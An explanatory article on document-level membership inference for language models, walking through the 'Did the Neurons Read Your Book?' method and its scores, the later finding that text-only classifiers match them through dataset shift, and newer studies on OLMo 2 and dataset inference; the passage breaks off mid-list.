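# "Did the Neurons Read Your Book?" and document-level membership inference for language models

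## The question the paper asked

Companies that build large language models have grown reluctant to disclose what text they train them on. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2023) asked whether an outside auditor with access to a finished model could tell if a given book or academic paper was in its training data. The paper's first answer was that an auditor fairly often could. It reported a score of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for academic papers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

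Those scores are not good evidence that the method works. In a follow-up, *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), the same four authors and two others found that a simple word-counting program could sort the same books and papers about as well without querying a language model. The documents inside the training data differed in wording from those outside it, and that difference alone could have produced the original scores.

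### Authors and versions

Matthieu Meeus, Marek Rei and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London wrote the paper with Shubham Jain of Sense Street. De Montjoye's group, now the AI Security and Privacy Lab, lists Jain as a former PhD student on its *Alumni* page. The group was called the Computational Privacy Group until November 2025 (AI Security and Privacy Lab, 2025). Its researchers mostly attack systems that are supposed to keep data private and measure how much information they can extract. They once estimated that 15 demographic attributes are enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The lab now lists synthetic data, image classifiers and language models among its targets.

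Meeus and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in October 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in Philadelphia in August 2024. In July, shortly before the conference, they added a footnote to the preprint's first page. They wrote that the results are "technically correct", but that the high scores might come from a systematic difference between the two sets of documents and not from the model's memory. Neither the proceedings version nor the abstract on the conference website includes this footnote, so anyone who finds the paper through USENIX gets the headline score without the caveat.

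### How a language model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenLLaMA, the model in these tests, has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them, and 1,000 tokens come to about 750 English words. For any stretch of preceding text (the context), the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

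p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end.

Meeus and colleagues give an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, which was in OpenLLaMA's training data. After the words "there are vague", the book continues with "rumors". The 7-billion-parameter model gave that token a probability of 0.088 and gave 0.183 to "susp", the start of a word like "suspicions". Choosing uniformly at random among 32,000 tokens would give each a probability of about 0.00003, so 0.088 is a strong prediction. But the model still ranked another token higher despite having trained on this sentence, so training on a book does not mean a model can recite it.

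Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.088 adds about 2.4 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7. Because training lowers the loss on the training texts in particular, a model tends to have a lower loss on them than on comparable texts from elsewhere. Researchers describe such a model as more confident on its training data.

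A single book has very little effect on the model, though. The books in the experiment averaged about 112,000 tokens, roughly one ten-millionth of the 1.2 trillion or so in OpenLLaMA's training set. Other things also raise the probabilities a model assigns to a text. Common words score high everywhere, formulaic prose is easy to predict, and the training data also includes passages of famous novels quoted on other web pages. Ideally, an auditor would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the book. Researchers do this with small models, but in the follow-up, Meeus and colleagues call it impractical for large ones because training costs too much.

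### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The idea comes from genetics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether one person's DNA is in a mixture of many people's, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of it. At each of several hundred thousand points where human genomes vary, the researchers checked whether the person's genotype was closer to the mixture or to a reference population, then added up the differences. Each point carries almost no information, but half a million together can show whether the person's DNA is present.

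The sum is informative only if the reference population matches the mixture and the person in ancestry. Otherwise, a person may be genetically closer to the mixture just because of their ancestry. Homer and colleagues stated this condition and put some effort into meeting it. The book test had much the same problem, but the misleading factor was the wording of old books instead of ancestry.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the problem to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attack relies on models often behaving differently on their training data than on other data. A common cause is overfitting, where a model does better on its training inputs than on other inputs "drawn from the same population". They trained imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on data they controlled. They then trained another model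 to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on training records from their outputs on other records. With 10,000 retail records in the training set, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models built on Google's service and 74% against those built on Amazon's.

Shokri and colleagues were worried about privacy. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, finding out that someone's record was among them reveals the diagnosis. Meeus and colleagues kept the second model, which they call a meta-classifier, but dropped the shadow models as impractical at the scale of a modern language model. They also recast the attacker as an auditor, who might be a regulator, a researcher or the author of a book. The auditor lacks the developer's list of training documents, though the book itself is not secret.

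### Passage, document, collection

What counts as one item is obvious for hospital records but not for text, and Meeus and colleagues sort the literature by the unit researchers ask about. Most have asked about a sequence, a passage of fixed length, typically at most 256 tokens (about 190 words). A document, which comes from one identifiable source and makes sense on its own, can range from a social media post of under 100 tokens to a book of more than 100,000. A few researchers have asked about whole datasets, which in a dispute might mean a publisher's catalogue or a newspaper's archive.

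An author who suspects a developer of using their book wants to know about that document as a whole. When the first preprint appeared, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers had already sued Meta over entire works, alleging that it trained LLaMA on pirated copies of their books. A passage can get into training data through a review, a page of quotations or somebody's homework, so even a correct finding about 190 words doesn't establish that the developer had the book. A finding about a whole catalogue doesn't settle the matter for a single author either, because it could rest entirely on other people's titles.

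Testing a whole document is also preferable for a statistical reason: faint evidence may add up across its passages, as it did across half a million points in the genome in Homer's work. A book of 112,000 tokens contains over 400 separate passages of 256 tokens. However, Meeus and colleagues caution that combining a meaningful signal over so many more tokens could be difficult. Even if the evidence does add up, it may reflect something other than the effect of training.

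### Grading a test on ten documents

Anyone who wants to know how good such a test is has to run it on documents whose status they already know. Suppose an auditor has ten, of which five were in the training data (members) and five were not (non-members). The test gives each document a score, and a higher score means that it is more likely to be a member. These invented results run from the highest score to the lowest:

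| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

The auditor has to choose a cutoff and flag everything above it. A cutoff just below rank 5 flags four of the five members, a true positive rate of 80%, but also wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. A stricter cutoff just below rank 2 reduces the false positive rate to zero but catches only two of the five members.

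The AUC (area under the curve) measures the ranking without using a single cutoff. It is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. Five members and five non-members make 25 member/non-member pairs. The member ranks higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/25, or 0.84.

An AUC like that may not help an author much, even though it sounds high. If only 50 of 1,000 books were in the training data, a test with the same rates as the line below rank 5 would flag 40 of the 50 members and 190 of the 950 other books. Only about one flagged book in six would have been in the training data. For this reason, researchers also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%, where an accusation is better supported.

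The AUC also does not depend on why the members ranked higher. If the five members happened to use older spellings than the five non-members, a test that looked only at spelling could get the same 0.84.

### OpenLLaMA and its training data

Checking a method's guesses about membership requires knowing which documents the model was trained on, which ruled out the best-known models of 2023. OpenAI had released no information on the training data of GPT-4. Meta had described the data behind its first LLaMA model but had not released the dataset. Meeus and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA to be "in full control of the training dataset".

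Meeus and colleagues ran their test on the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Summaries of the paper often describe it as a test of LLaMA, an easy mistake given the similar names. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley AI Research trained OpenLLaMA from scratch. According to the model card, openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA*, they followed Meta's architecture and training settings and changed only the dataset, which is the difference that matters for a study of training data. Meeus and colleagues suggested testing LLaMA itself in future work.

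The dataset is RedPajama, which Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe in *RedPajama* as a "best-effort reproduction" of the training data in Meta's LLaMA report. Most of its 1.2 trillion tokens come from web pages, with 26 billion from books and 28 billion from academic papers on the preprint server arXiv. Meta's report gave each source about a paragraph, so the team had to fill in gaps. For example, it did not specify which web snapshots from 2017 to 2020 Meta had used, and Weber and colleagues picked five from 2019 to 2023. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result, it scored 4.1 points below LLaMA on a standard set of benchmarks. They attribute this partly to their older training hardware and partly to the data, which probably didn't match Meta's exactly.

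The books are the least clear part. Meta used Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of mostly public-domain books, and Books3, a collection of around 200,000 books from pirate sites. Weber and colleagues used PG-19, a subset of Gutenberg, and at first included Books3 too, but withdrew it over copyright. Their figure of 26 billion tokens probably still includes Books3, because PG-19's 28,752 books, at 112,000 tokens each, would come to only a little over 3 billion.

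Meeus and colleagues could still use RedPajama to tell which books were in the training data, because they took their member books only from PG-19. They took non-members from books that Project Gutenberg added later, and used their knowledge of RedPajama to check for overlap. With a closed model, an auditor would have to infer both members and non-members from release dates and from what developers are known to use.

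## How the test works and what it reported

Meeus and colleagues reduce a whole book or paper to a profile of how well the model predicts its tokens. They train a meta-classifier on the profiles of documents that the auditor already knows were or were not in the model's training data, then use it to predict whether other documents were.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor has to be able to send the model any text, as often as they like, and get back a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. They also need the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the model's tokens. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Mistral 7B gets both, but the test can't be run on a closed model that returns only text. Requiring a probability for every token is slightly stricter than necessary, because the version of the test that scored best uses only the probabilities of the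 actual next token and the model's top guess at each position.

The model must also be a base model, one trained only to predict the next token. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions or to give the answers people prefer, and some watermark its output. Any of these can shift the probabilities. Meeus and colleagues left the effect on their test to future work.

Finally, the auditor needs known members and known non-members of the same kind as the document being tested, such as other books if it is a book. Members are fairly easy to find because most developers draw on the same public sources, but the auditor may have to wait for enough newer documents to serve as non-members. arXiv gains more than 10,000 papers a month, so an auditor could have 1,000 non-members within weeks. Project Gutenberg adds only a handful of books a day, so the wait would be several months.

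### Building the two sets

The newest book in PG-19 was added to Project Gutenberg on February 10, 2019. Meeus and colleagues downloaded all 9,542 English books added after that date as possible non-members. These books and the ones in PG-19 differed in when they were first published, and a classifier could easily tell a book from the 1700s from one from the 1900s by its style. The researchers therefore kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910. Within that range, the publication years of members and non-members seemed similar, so the researchers were confident that the classifier would detect whether a model had trained on a book, rather than changes in the language.

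The cutoff for papers was the end of February 2023, the last month RedPajama covers. Members came from the roughly 1.5 million arXiv papers in the dataset, and non-members from about 155,000 papers posted from March 2023 on. RedPajama stores papers as LaTeX, a typesetting code, without the bibliography, comments or anything before the first section heading. The team processed the newer papers the same way. They matched the books by date but not the papers, so every non-member paper is newer than every member.

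The researchers dropped documents of fewer than 5,000 tokens, so that every remaining document was well above the 2,048 tokens that OpenLLaMA can take in at once. They then drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members each for books and papers, and divided each set into five folds of 400 documents, half members and half non-members. Books and papers had separate meta-classifiers. Each was trained on four folds and tested on the fifth, and this was repeated until every fold had been the test fold once. The reported scores are averages over the five rounds.

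### From probabilities to a verdict

**Querying the model.** A book is too long for the model to process at once, so the auditor splits it into windows of fixed length. The model makes no useful prediction for the first token of a window, because nothing precedes it. Consecutive windows therefore overlap by one token, so that every token except the document's first gets a probability. A book of 112,000 tokens takes 882 windows of 128 tokens, or 55 windows of 2,048. Longer windows give the model more context and usually improve its predictions, but better predictions do not necessarily reveal more about training. Meeus and colleagues tried windows of 128, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Running all the books through the model took about a day on their hardware.

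Common words score high everywhere and rare words score low, so without a correction, a book full of unusual words would look unfamiliar even if the model had trained on it. Earlier methods corrected for this by comparing the model's loss with the passage's compressed size or with a second model's loss. Compression gives only one number for a whole passage, not one per token. A second model would need exactly the same tokenizer, and often no such model exists.

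The authors instead divide by a reference value R, which they compute for each token in the vocabulary from the 1,600 documents in the training folds. One version of R is the token frequency (TF), the token's share of all the tokens in those documents. A token that never appears gets half the lowest frequency found. The other is the general probability (GP), the average probability the model gives the token over every position in those documents, including positions where another token comes next. GP reflects the contexts a token appears in and covers tokens that the documents lack, but it requires the model's full list of probabilities at each position.

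If p is the probability of the token that actually comes next and p_max is the probability of the model's top guess, the options are:

- no normalisation: p
- RatioNorm: p / R
- MaxNorm: (1 − (p_max − p)) / R

MaxNorm accounts for the gap between the true token's probability and that of the model's top prediction. A true token can have a probability of 0.01 because many continuations were plausible, or because the model gave another token a high probability. RatioNorm treats these cases alike. MaxNorm gives a much lower value in the second case, and the authors guessed that this gap would help indicate membership. Whichever option the auditor uses, the token's final value, called its feature, is the negative logarithm of the result. With no normalisation, this is the token's contribution to the loss.

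A book now has about 112,000 features and a paper about 19,000, but a classifier needs the same number of inputs for every document. The method therefore summarises the features in one of two ways. The simpler summary uses the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and nine percentiles. The other is a histogram, which divides the range of values into 1,000 equal-width bins and records the fraction of the document's tokens in each. The histogram loses the order of the tokens but keeps the shape of the distribution, which the thirteen numbers in the simpler summary can miss.

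The meta-classifier is a random forest of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to five yes-or-no tests to the inputs in sequence, and the forest combines the trees' results. "Did the Neurons Read Your Book?" uses a forest because it can detect patterns that depend on several bins at once, or that don't simply rise or fall with one of them. The share of members it finds at a given false positive rate depends on where the auditor sets the cutoff on its output.

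### One token, worked through

In the *Brothers Karamazov* example, the true next token, "rumors", had a probability of 0.088 and the top guess had 0.183. Suppose that "rumors" makes up 0.00001 of the tokens in the reference documents (an invented figure, for illustration). With natural logarithms, the features are:

| Normalisation | Calculation | Result | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.088 | 2.43 |
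| RatioNormTF | 0.088 / 0.00001 | 8,800 | −9.08 |
| MaxNormTF | (1 − 0.095) / 0.00001 | 90,500 | −11.41 |

The RatioNormTF result means that the model gave "rumors" 8,800 times the probability that its frequency alone would suggest.

The MaxNormTF feature for "rumors" is the sum of −11.51 from the token's frequency and +0.10 from the model's prediction. If "rumors" had been the model's top prediction, the feature would have been −11.51 instead of −11.41. For a token that makes up 5% of the text, the frequency part is −3.00. The prediction part grows when the model gives a high probability to the wrong token. It would be about +2.2 if the top prediction had a probability of 0.90 and the true token 0.01. For many tokens, though, most of the feature comes from how common the token is, so the histogram of a whole book partly reflects its vocabulary, regardless of what the model has learned.

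### The scores

The best combination, 128-token windows with MaxNormTF and the histogram, reached AUCs of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers. Meeus and colleagues themselves later cast doubt on these results. At a false positive rate of 10%, the test identified 64.4% of the member books and 19.5% of the member papers. At 1%, it identified 18.75% of the books and 5.92% of the papers. These last two figures are rough because each test fold held only 200 non-members, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to two documents.

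Choosing the best of 30 combinations on the same folds that supply the reported score can inflate the result. That hardly matters here, since all six combinations of MaxNorm with the histogram scored at least 0.849 on books. The AUCs for 128-token windows show how much each choice contributed:

| Normalisation | Books, summary statistics | Books, histogram | Papers, summary statistics | Papers, histogram |
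|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 0.566 | 0.617 | 0.579 |
| RatioNormTF | 0.605 | 0.766 | 0.609 | 0.644 |
| RatioNormGP | 0.621 | 0.779 | 0.605 | 0.643 |
| MaxNormTF | 0.620 | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.678 |
| MaxNormGP | 0.626 | 0.849 | 0.635 | 0.675 |

For books, neither the histogram nor the normalisation helps much alone. A histogram of raw probabilities scores 0.566 and MaxNormTF with summary statistics scores 0.620, while MaxNormTF with a histogram scores 0.856. Meeus and colleagues concluded that the evidence of membership lies in the detailed distribution of token values rather than in averages. The same pattern would appear if the evidence lay in the distribution of common and rare words, because that distribution enters the features only through normalisation and a histogram can record it in detail.

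The gains for papers are smaller and less consistent. "Did the Neurons Read Your Book?" reports that every kind of normalisation improved on raw probabilities, but both RatioNorm versions scored slightly below raw probabilities with summary statistics and 128-token windows.

### Passage-level methods on the same documents

Meeus and colleagues also tested how well passage-level methods work when applied to whole documents. They drew 40 random passages of 128 tokens from each book or paper and scored each passage in several ways. The simplest score is the model's loss. Others divide the loss by the compressed size of the passage (Zlib), by the loss on the same passage in lower case (Lower), or by the loss of a reference model (Ratio). The Neighborhood method compares the loss on the passage with the loss on 50 near-copies, each with one token replaced. Min-K% Prob, which another team proposed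 at about the same time, uses only the least probable tokens in a passage, here the lowest 20%.

They combined the 40 passage scores into one document score by either averaging them or counting how many passed a cutoff. No method scored above 0.559 on books or 0.572 on papers. Min-K% Prob reached at most 0.523 on books and 0.557 on papers.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The best baseline on books was Ratio with OpenLLaMA-3B as the reference model, but OpenLLaMA-3B also trained on the member books, so it cannot show how hard those books are for a model that had not trained on them. With GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, as the reference, the averaged score for books was 0.407. That is far enough below 0.5 to separate the two groups of books, but in the wrong direction, because OpenLLaMA did worse, relative to GPT-2, on the books it had trained on. Some other difference between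 the groups must have outweighed any effect of training.

The baselines also used only 5,120 tokens per document, less than 5% of an average book. That doesn't explain the gap, because the new method scored 0.62 on books from excerpts of 100 tokens. A more important difference is that the meta-classifier learned from 1,600 labelled documents how to recognize members, whereas the baselines could learn at most a cutoff.

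More recent work suggests that the low baseline scores were not limited to OpenLLaMA. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one of each pair to put into the training data. On 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the chosen document once, the loss had an AUC of 0.519, Zlib 0.517 and Min-K% 0.527, all computed over whole documents. The best score that needed no reference model had an AUC of 0.566. None of them identified more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

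### Changing the model and the excerpt

Meeus and colleagues got similar results when they varied the window length, the model size and the precision of the model's numbers. With MaxNormTF and the histogram, the AUC for books was 0.856, 0.854 and 0.855 for the three window lengths. It was also about the same for the models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Storing the 7-billion-parameter model's numbers with 4 bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory, lowered the AUC to 0.841, and the 8-bit and 32-bit versions scored 0.835 and 0.843. These differences are about as large as the variation between folds.

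The result for model size is surprising if the test measures memory, because earlier research had found that larger models memorise more. Meeus and colleagues pointed out that their smallest model was already large by the standards of that research, and that recognising a whole document is a different task from extracting a specific string such as an email address.

The test worked better with more text. To measure this, "Did the Neurons Read Your Book?" used only books of at least 25,000 tokens, which excluded 13.2% of the books, and treated a random excerpt from each as the whole document. The AUC rose steadily from 0.62 with 100-token excerpts to 0.83 with 25,000-token excerpts. An auditor with only part of a book could therefore get most of the reported performance.

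The authors suggest that books scored much higher than papers partly because the average book is about six times as long, which gives the test more to work with. But in this experiment, books cut down to 25,000 tokens still scored 0.83, far above the 0.678 for papers, so the length of the tested text cannot account for most of the gap. The model did still train on the full books, where characters' names recur often, and that repetition might have strengthened its memory of them.

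The authors also suggest that LaTeX code uses a narrower range of tokens than literary prose, and that Gutenberg books are more likely than papers to have copies elsewhere on the web. Such copies would be more common for books that joined the library early, which are the members. If so, the model was trained on many member books more than once, although the authors assumed it was trained on each only once. The books result would then overstate how detectable a book is after training on a single copy. The authors did not test which of these explanations is right.

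### What a flagged book would mean

Suppose the books figures held up outside the experiment. As in the earlier example of 1,000 books, the chance that a flagged book is really a member (the precision) would depend on the share of members among the books the auditor checks. If that share is m, then

precision = m × TPR / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the experiment half the books were members. With a TPR of 18.75% and an FPR of 1%, the precision is then 0.1875 / (0.1875 + 0.01), or about 95%. If only one book in a hundred were a member, it would fall to about 16%. For papers, the same calculation gives about 86% when half are members and under 6% when one in a hundred is. In every case most members go unflagged, so a negative result would do little to clear a developer.

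Banaei and colleagues made the same calculation for OLMo 2 using the best possible comparison, a twin model whose training differed only in the inserted documents. Even with this model, which no real auditor would have, a single cutoff for all documents identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Members made up 79% of flagged documents when half the candidates were members, 17% when 5% were, and 0.8% when 0.2% were.

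## Whether the test detected training or differences between texts

A book can score high because OpenLLaMA trained on it or because the text of the member books differs from that of the non-member books. The precision figures above rely on the first explanation. In their follow-up, Meeus and colleagues checked for the second by trying to separate the two groups without the language model.

### A classifier that never queries the model

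The researchers' control is a text-only classifier. It counts how often each word occurs in a document, ignores word order, and passes the counts to a random forest. To keep it simple, they used only words found in at least 5% of the training documents and limited each of the 500 trees to two yes-or-no tests in sequence. They trained the classifier on 80% of the labelled documents, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five runs. If members and non-members were random draws from the same pool, the classifier should do no better than guessing.

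| Documents | Original test (AUC) | Text-only classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Books, full text | 0.856 | 0.997 |
| Books without the first and last 10% | not reported | 0.889 |
| Papers | 0.678 | 0.690 |

For the full books, the follow-up reports 0.997 in its results table and 0.97 in its text. By either figure, the control clearly beat the original test on books, and it did about as well on papers.

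This means that the scores are not evidence of memory, though the original test may still have picked up something from training. A meta-classifier can use differences in wording and traces of training at the same time, and the AUC doesn't separate them.

An auditor can't fix this by requiring a test to beat the control. When the control scores 0.997, even a test that detects training can score only slightly higher. A control score near 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the texts are alike either, because a more capable classifier might find differences that word counts miss.

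### What gave the documents away

For the full books, the most useful words included "gutenberg", "ebook", "online" and "http". Project Gutenberg books begin and end with standard text, such as a note about the transcription, and its wording has changed over time. Meeus and colleagues had originally kept only the text between each file's start and end markers, but some of the standard text evidently remained.

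Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, rebuilt the book dataset from its published description and looked only at the first 1,000 characters of each book. Using short strings in that text, they identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 18.75% for the original test. One clue was the link to a book's web version, which ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones.

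Cutting the first and last 10% of each book removed the template text, but words such as "colored", "mediæval" and a racial slur still helped distinguish members from non-members. Books added to the library later had less old-fashioned typography and fewer offensive terms. Using only the text of the books, Das and colleagues still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, close to what the original test achieved using the model.

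Matching the books by year of first publication could not remove these differences, because membership depended on whether a book was in the library by February 2019. Two novels from 1880 could differ in their templates and in how they were transcribed if one went online in 2005 and the other in 2021.

The papers no longer had bibliographies, but their text still contained citation commands, which often include the year of the cited work. Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022. This rule found 10.6% of the member papers with no false positives, while the original test found 5.92% at a 1% false positive rate.

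### How the problem came to light

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) gave the first warning in February 2024, four months after the original preprint. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, they tested five passage-level methods on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training data, the Pile, comes with a randomly chosen test set that the models did not train on. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 except on code from GitHub. When the researchers instead used non-members from after the training cut-off, the scores rose as the gap in time widened. They suggested that this gap explained earlier successes.

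The main concern was WikiMIA, a dataset that Weijia Shi and colleagues built to test Min-K% Prob. Its members are extracts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from 2023 or later. The same team's BookMIA compares extracts from books that GPT-3 appeared to have memorised with extracts from books first published in 2023 or later. The text-only classifier in the follow-up scored 0.99 on WikiMIA, mostly from the years mentioned in the text, and 0.94 on BookMIA, where one group often used "didn't" and the other "did not". The best published score on BookMIA from a method that used the model was 0.88.

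Three more papers appeared in June 2024. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out data, so that Pythia had trained on neither group. Min-K% Prob still separated the groups with an AUC of about 0.7. Das and colleagues and Meeus and colleagues posted their text-only controls within a week of each other. Meeus and colleagues added the footnote to their original preprint in July.

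They later expanded the follow-up for SaTML 2025, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and listed at least ten newer attack methods that researchers had evaluated on WikiMIA, BookMIA or similar datasets. Other researchers had used such data to judge whether watermarking protects training text or whether a model has "unlearned" something, so the flaw could have distorted those findings too.

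### Retests on papers

Meeus and colleagues then retested their method on two sets of papers with much smaller differences between members and non-members. For the first, they tested Pythia-6.9B on papers from the Pile's random split. For the second, they tested OpenLLaMA-7B again, but with members from February 2023, just before its training cut-off, and non-members from March 2023, just after it.

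The second design borrows from regression discontinuity, a technique in economics. Families just below the income limit for a welfare programme are much like families just above it, so comparing them can show the programme's effect. Likewise, papers posted a few weeks apart should differ little except in whether the model trained on them.

| Papers | Text-only classifier (AUC) | Original test, best setting (AUC) |
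|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 0.690 | 0.678 |
| February and March 2023 | 0.534 | 0.513 |
| Random split of the Pile | 0.502 | 0.513 |

The February–March result is the most direct evidence against the original score for papers, because the model and the source of the documents stayed the same. The test lost most of its success once most of the difference in dates was gone.

The retests also used only the first 5,000 words of each paper and windows of 2,048 tokens, whereas the best original score came from full papers and 128-token windows. The window length probably matters little, since the original test scored 0.668 on papers with the longer windows. The shorter texts could have lowered the scores more. Overlap between the training data and the held-out papers may also have lowered the scores on the Pile. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 39.3% of the seven-word sequences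 in the Pile's held-out arXiv papers also occur in the training data. One of the other settings in the retest reached 0.548 on the Pile, so a small real signal is still possible.

Even texts written a month apart differ somewhat in wording. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and "iccvfinalcopy" comes from the template for a computer vision conference with a deadline that month.

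The follow-up reports no equivalent retest for books, so it is unknown how much of the 0.856 would remain in a clean comparison. The cut-off design needs many documents from near the cut-off, which are easy to get from arXiv but hard to get from a library that adds a handful of books a day.

More recent results for passage-level methods are no better. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of a model saved partway through training, and treated text it had already processed as members and text it had not yet processed as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data before training, the two groups should not differ in wording, and four text-only controls scored between 0.490 and 0.505. None of the six methods tested did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

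### How the histogram could record vocabulary

Neither paper by Meeus and colleagues explains how a method that works from the model's predictions would pick up differences in wording. The possible explanation below is inferred from the formula for MaxNormTF, the normalisation behind the best scores, and is not a published finding.

In the "rumors" example, the feature was the sum of a part from the token's frequency, R, and a part from the model's prediction. When the model's top guess is the true token, the part from the prediction is zero, and only the logarithm of the frequency remains:

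−log(1/R) = log R

At these positions, it makes no difference whether the model gave the token a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

The histogram is fine enough to preserve much of this information. The 1,600 reference books contain about 180 million tokens, so the log-frequency runs from about −19 for a token that occurs once to about −3 for the most common ones. Dividing this range into 1,000 bins makes each bin a few hundredths wide, so tokens whose frequencies differ by a few per cent usually fall into different bins. If newer books use a spelling or template word less often, fewer of their tokens fall into that word's bin. A random forest can learn this pattern much as it learns from word counts.

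This would fit the finding that the score for books barely changed with the model's size or numerical precision. A larger or less precise model makes somewhat different predictions, but R stays the same. The stable score doesn't prove the cause, though, because the feature still depends on the model wherever the top guess is wrong, and Meeus and colleagues suggested in the original paper that small changes in precision might matter little over more than 100,000 tokens. Neither paper reports the simple check of building the histogram from log R alone, without any language model, and seeing how close the score comes to 0.856.

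### Whether training on one document leaves a trace

A score near 0.5 could mean that training on a document leaves no trace, or that the method fails to find the trace. Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm could distinguish these explanations in their OLMo 2 study, published in October 2026, because they could compare their model with a twin, the developer's own released model. Both models had processed the same data in the same order, except in the 0.2% of training slots that the researchers filled in their model's data with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by a coin toss.

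A single exposure did have a measurable effect. In 85.4% of the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the document in the training data gained more probability relative to the twin than the other document did. The average difference was about 2% per token.

That was still too little to identify most documents. With the twin as a reference model, the AUC was 0.767, against at most 0.566 without one, but the test still caught only the 3.8% of members mentioned earlier. Identification is difficult partly because training on some documents also makes similar documents more predictable. For arXiv papers kept out of training, the gain in predictability from the other papers in the data was almost twice what a paper gained from its own inclusion. With a separate cutoff for each type of document, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5% of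 full arXiv papers.

For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but the rest of the paper added only 0.003. By that point, most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between papers, which more text from the same paper can't average out. The study included no books, but if the same is true of them, most of a book's 112,000 tokens would add little.

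Repetition helped much more. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught 41% of papers that the model had trained on four times and 79% of those it had trained on eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that most papers become detectable between four and eight exposures. A famous book with many copies online might therefore be much easier to detect than an obscure one. After the developer further trained the model to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

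All of these results come from one small model and one late stage of its training. Documents from the much longer first stage might leave a weaker trace. Even within the final stage, documents from roughly the first sixth kept at most about 21% of their initial effect.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a more compute-intensive method, the shadow-model approach that "Did the Neurons Read Your Book?" had dropped as impractical. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. To test a text, they compared the target model's loss on it with the losses of 128 other models, only some of which had been trained on it.

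When each model trained once on the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend between them. A 140-million-parameter model trained once on about 1 million texts, less than the rule recommends, reached 0.753. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Many predictions about single texts were close to random and could flip when the random order of training changed. The texts averaged only about 400 tokens, so the study provides little direct evidence about books. But its results are consistent with the OLMo 2 study's finding that one exposure is detectable on average but rarely enough to identify a particular text.

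### Testing a collection

Combining results from many documents can give strong evidence of training even when the result for each document is weak. Using the twin as a reference, Banaei and colleagues estimated that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. They estimated that it takes 14 pairs if the reference is a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if it is the public checkpoint from before the final training stage, which is a more realistic reference for an outsider.

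Maini and colleagues had already proposed a collection-level method, called dataset inference, that doesn't need a twin. Suppose an author suspects that a developer trained on their published work. The author supplies that work along with similar writing that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts. The method works as follows:

1. Split both sets of text in half.
2. Score the first halves with many membership tests, and train a simple model to find which tests separate the published work from the drafts.
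3. Combine the useful tests into one score and apply it to the second halves.
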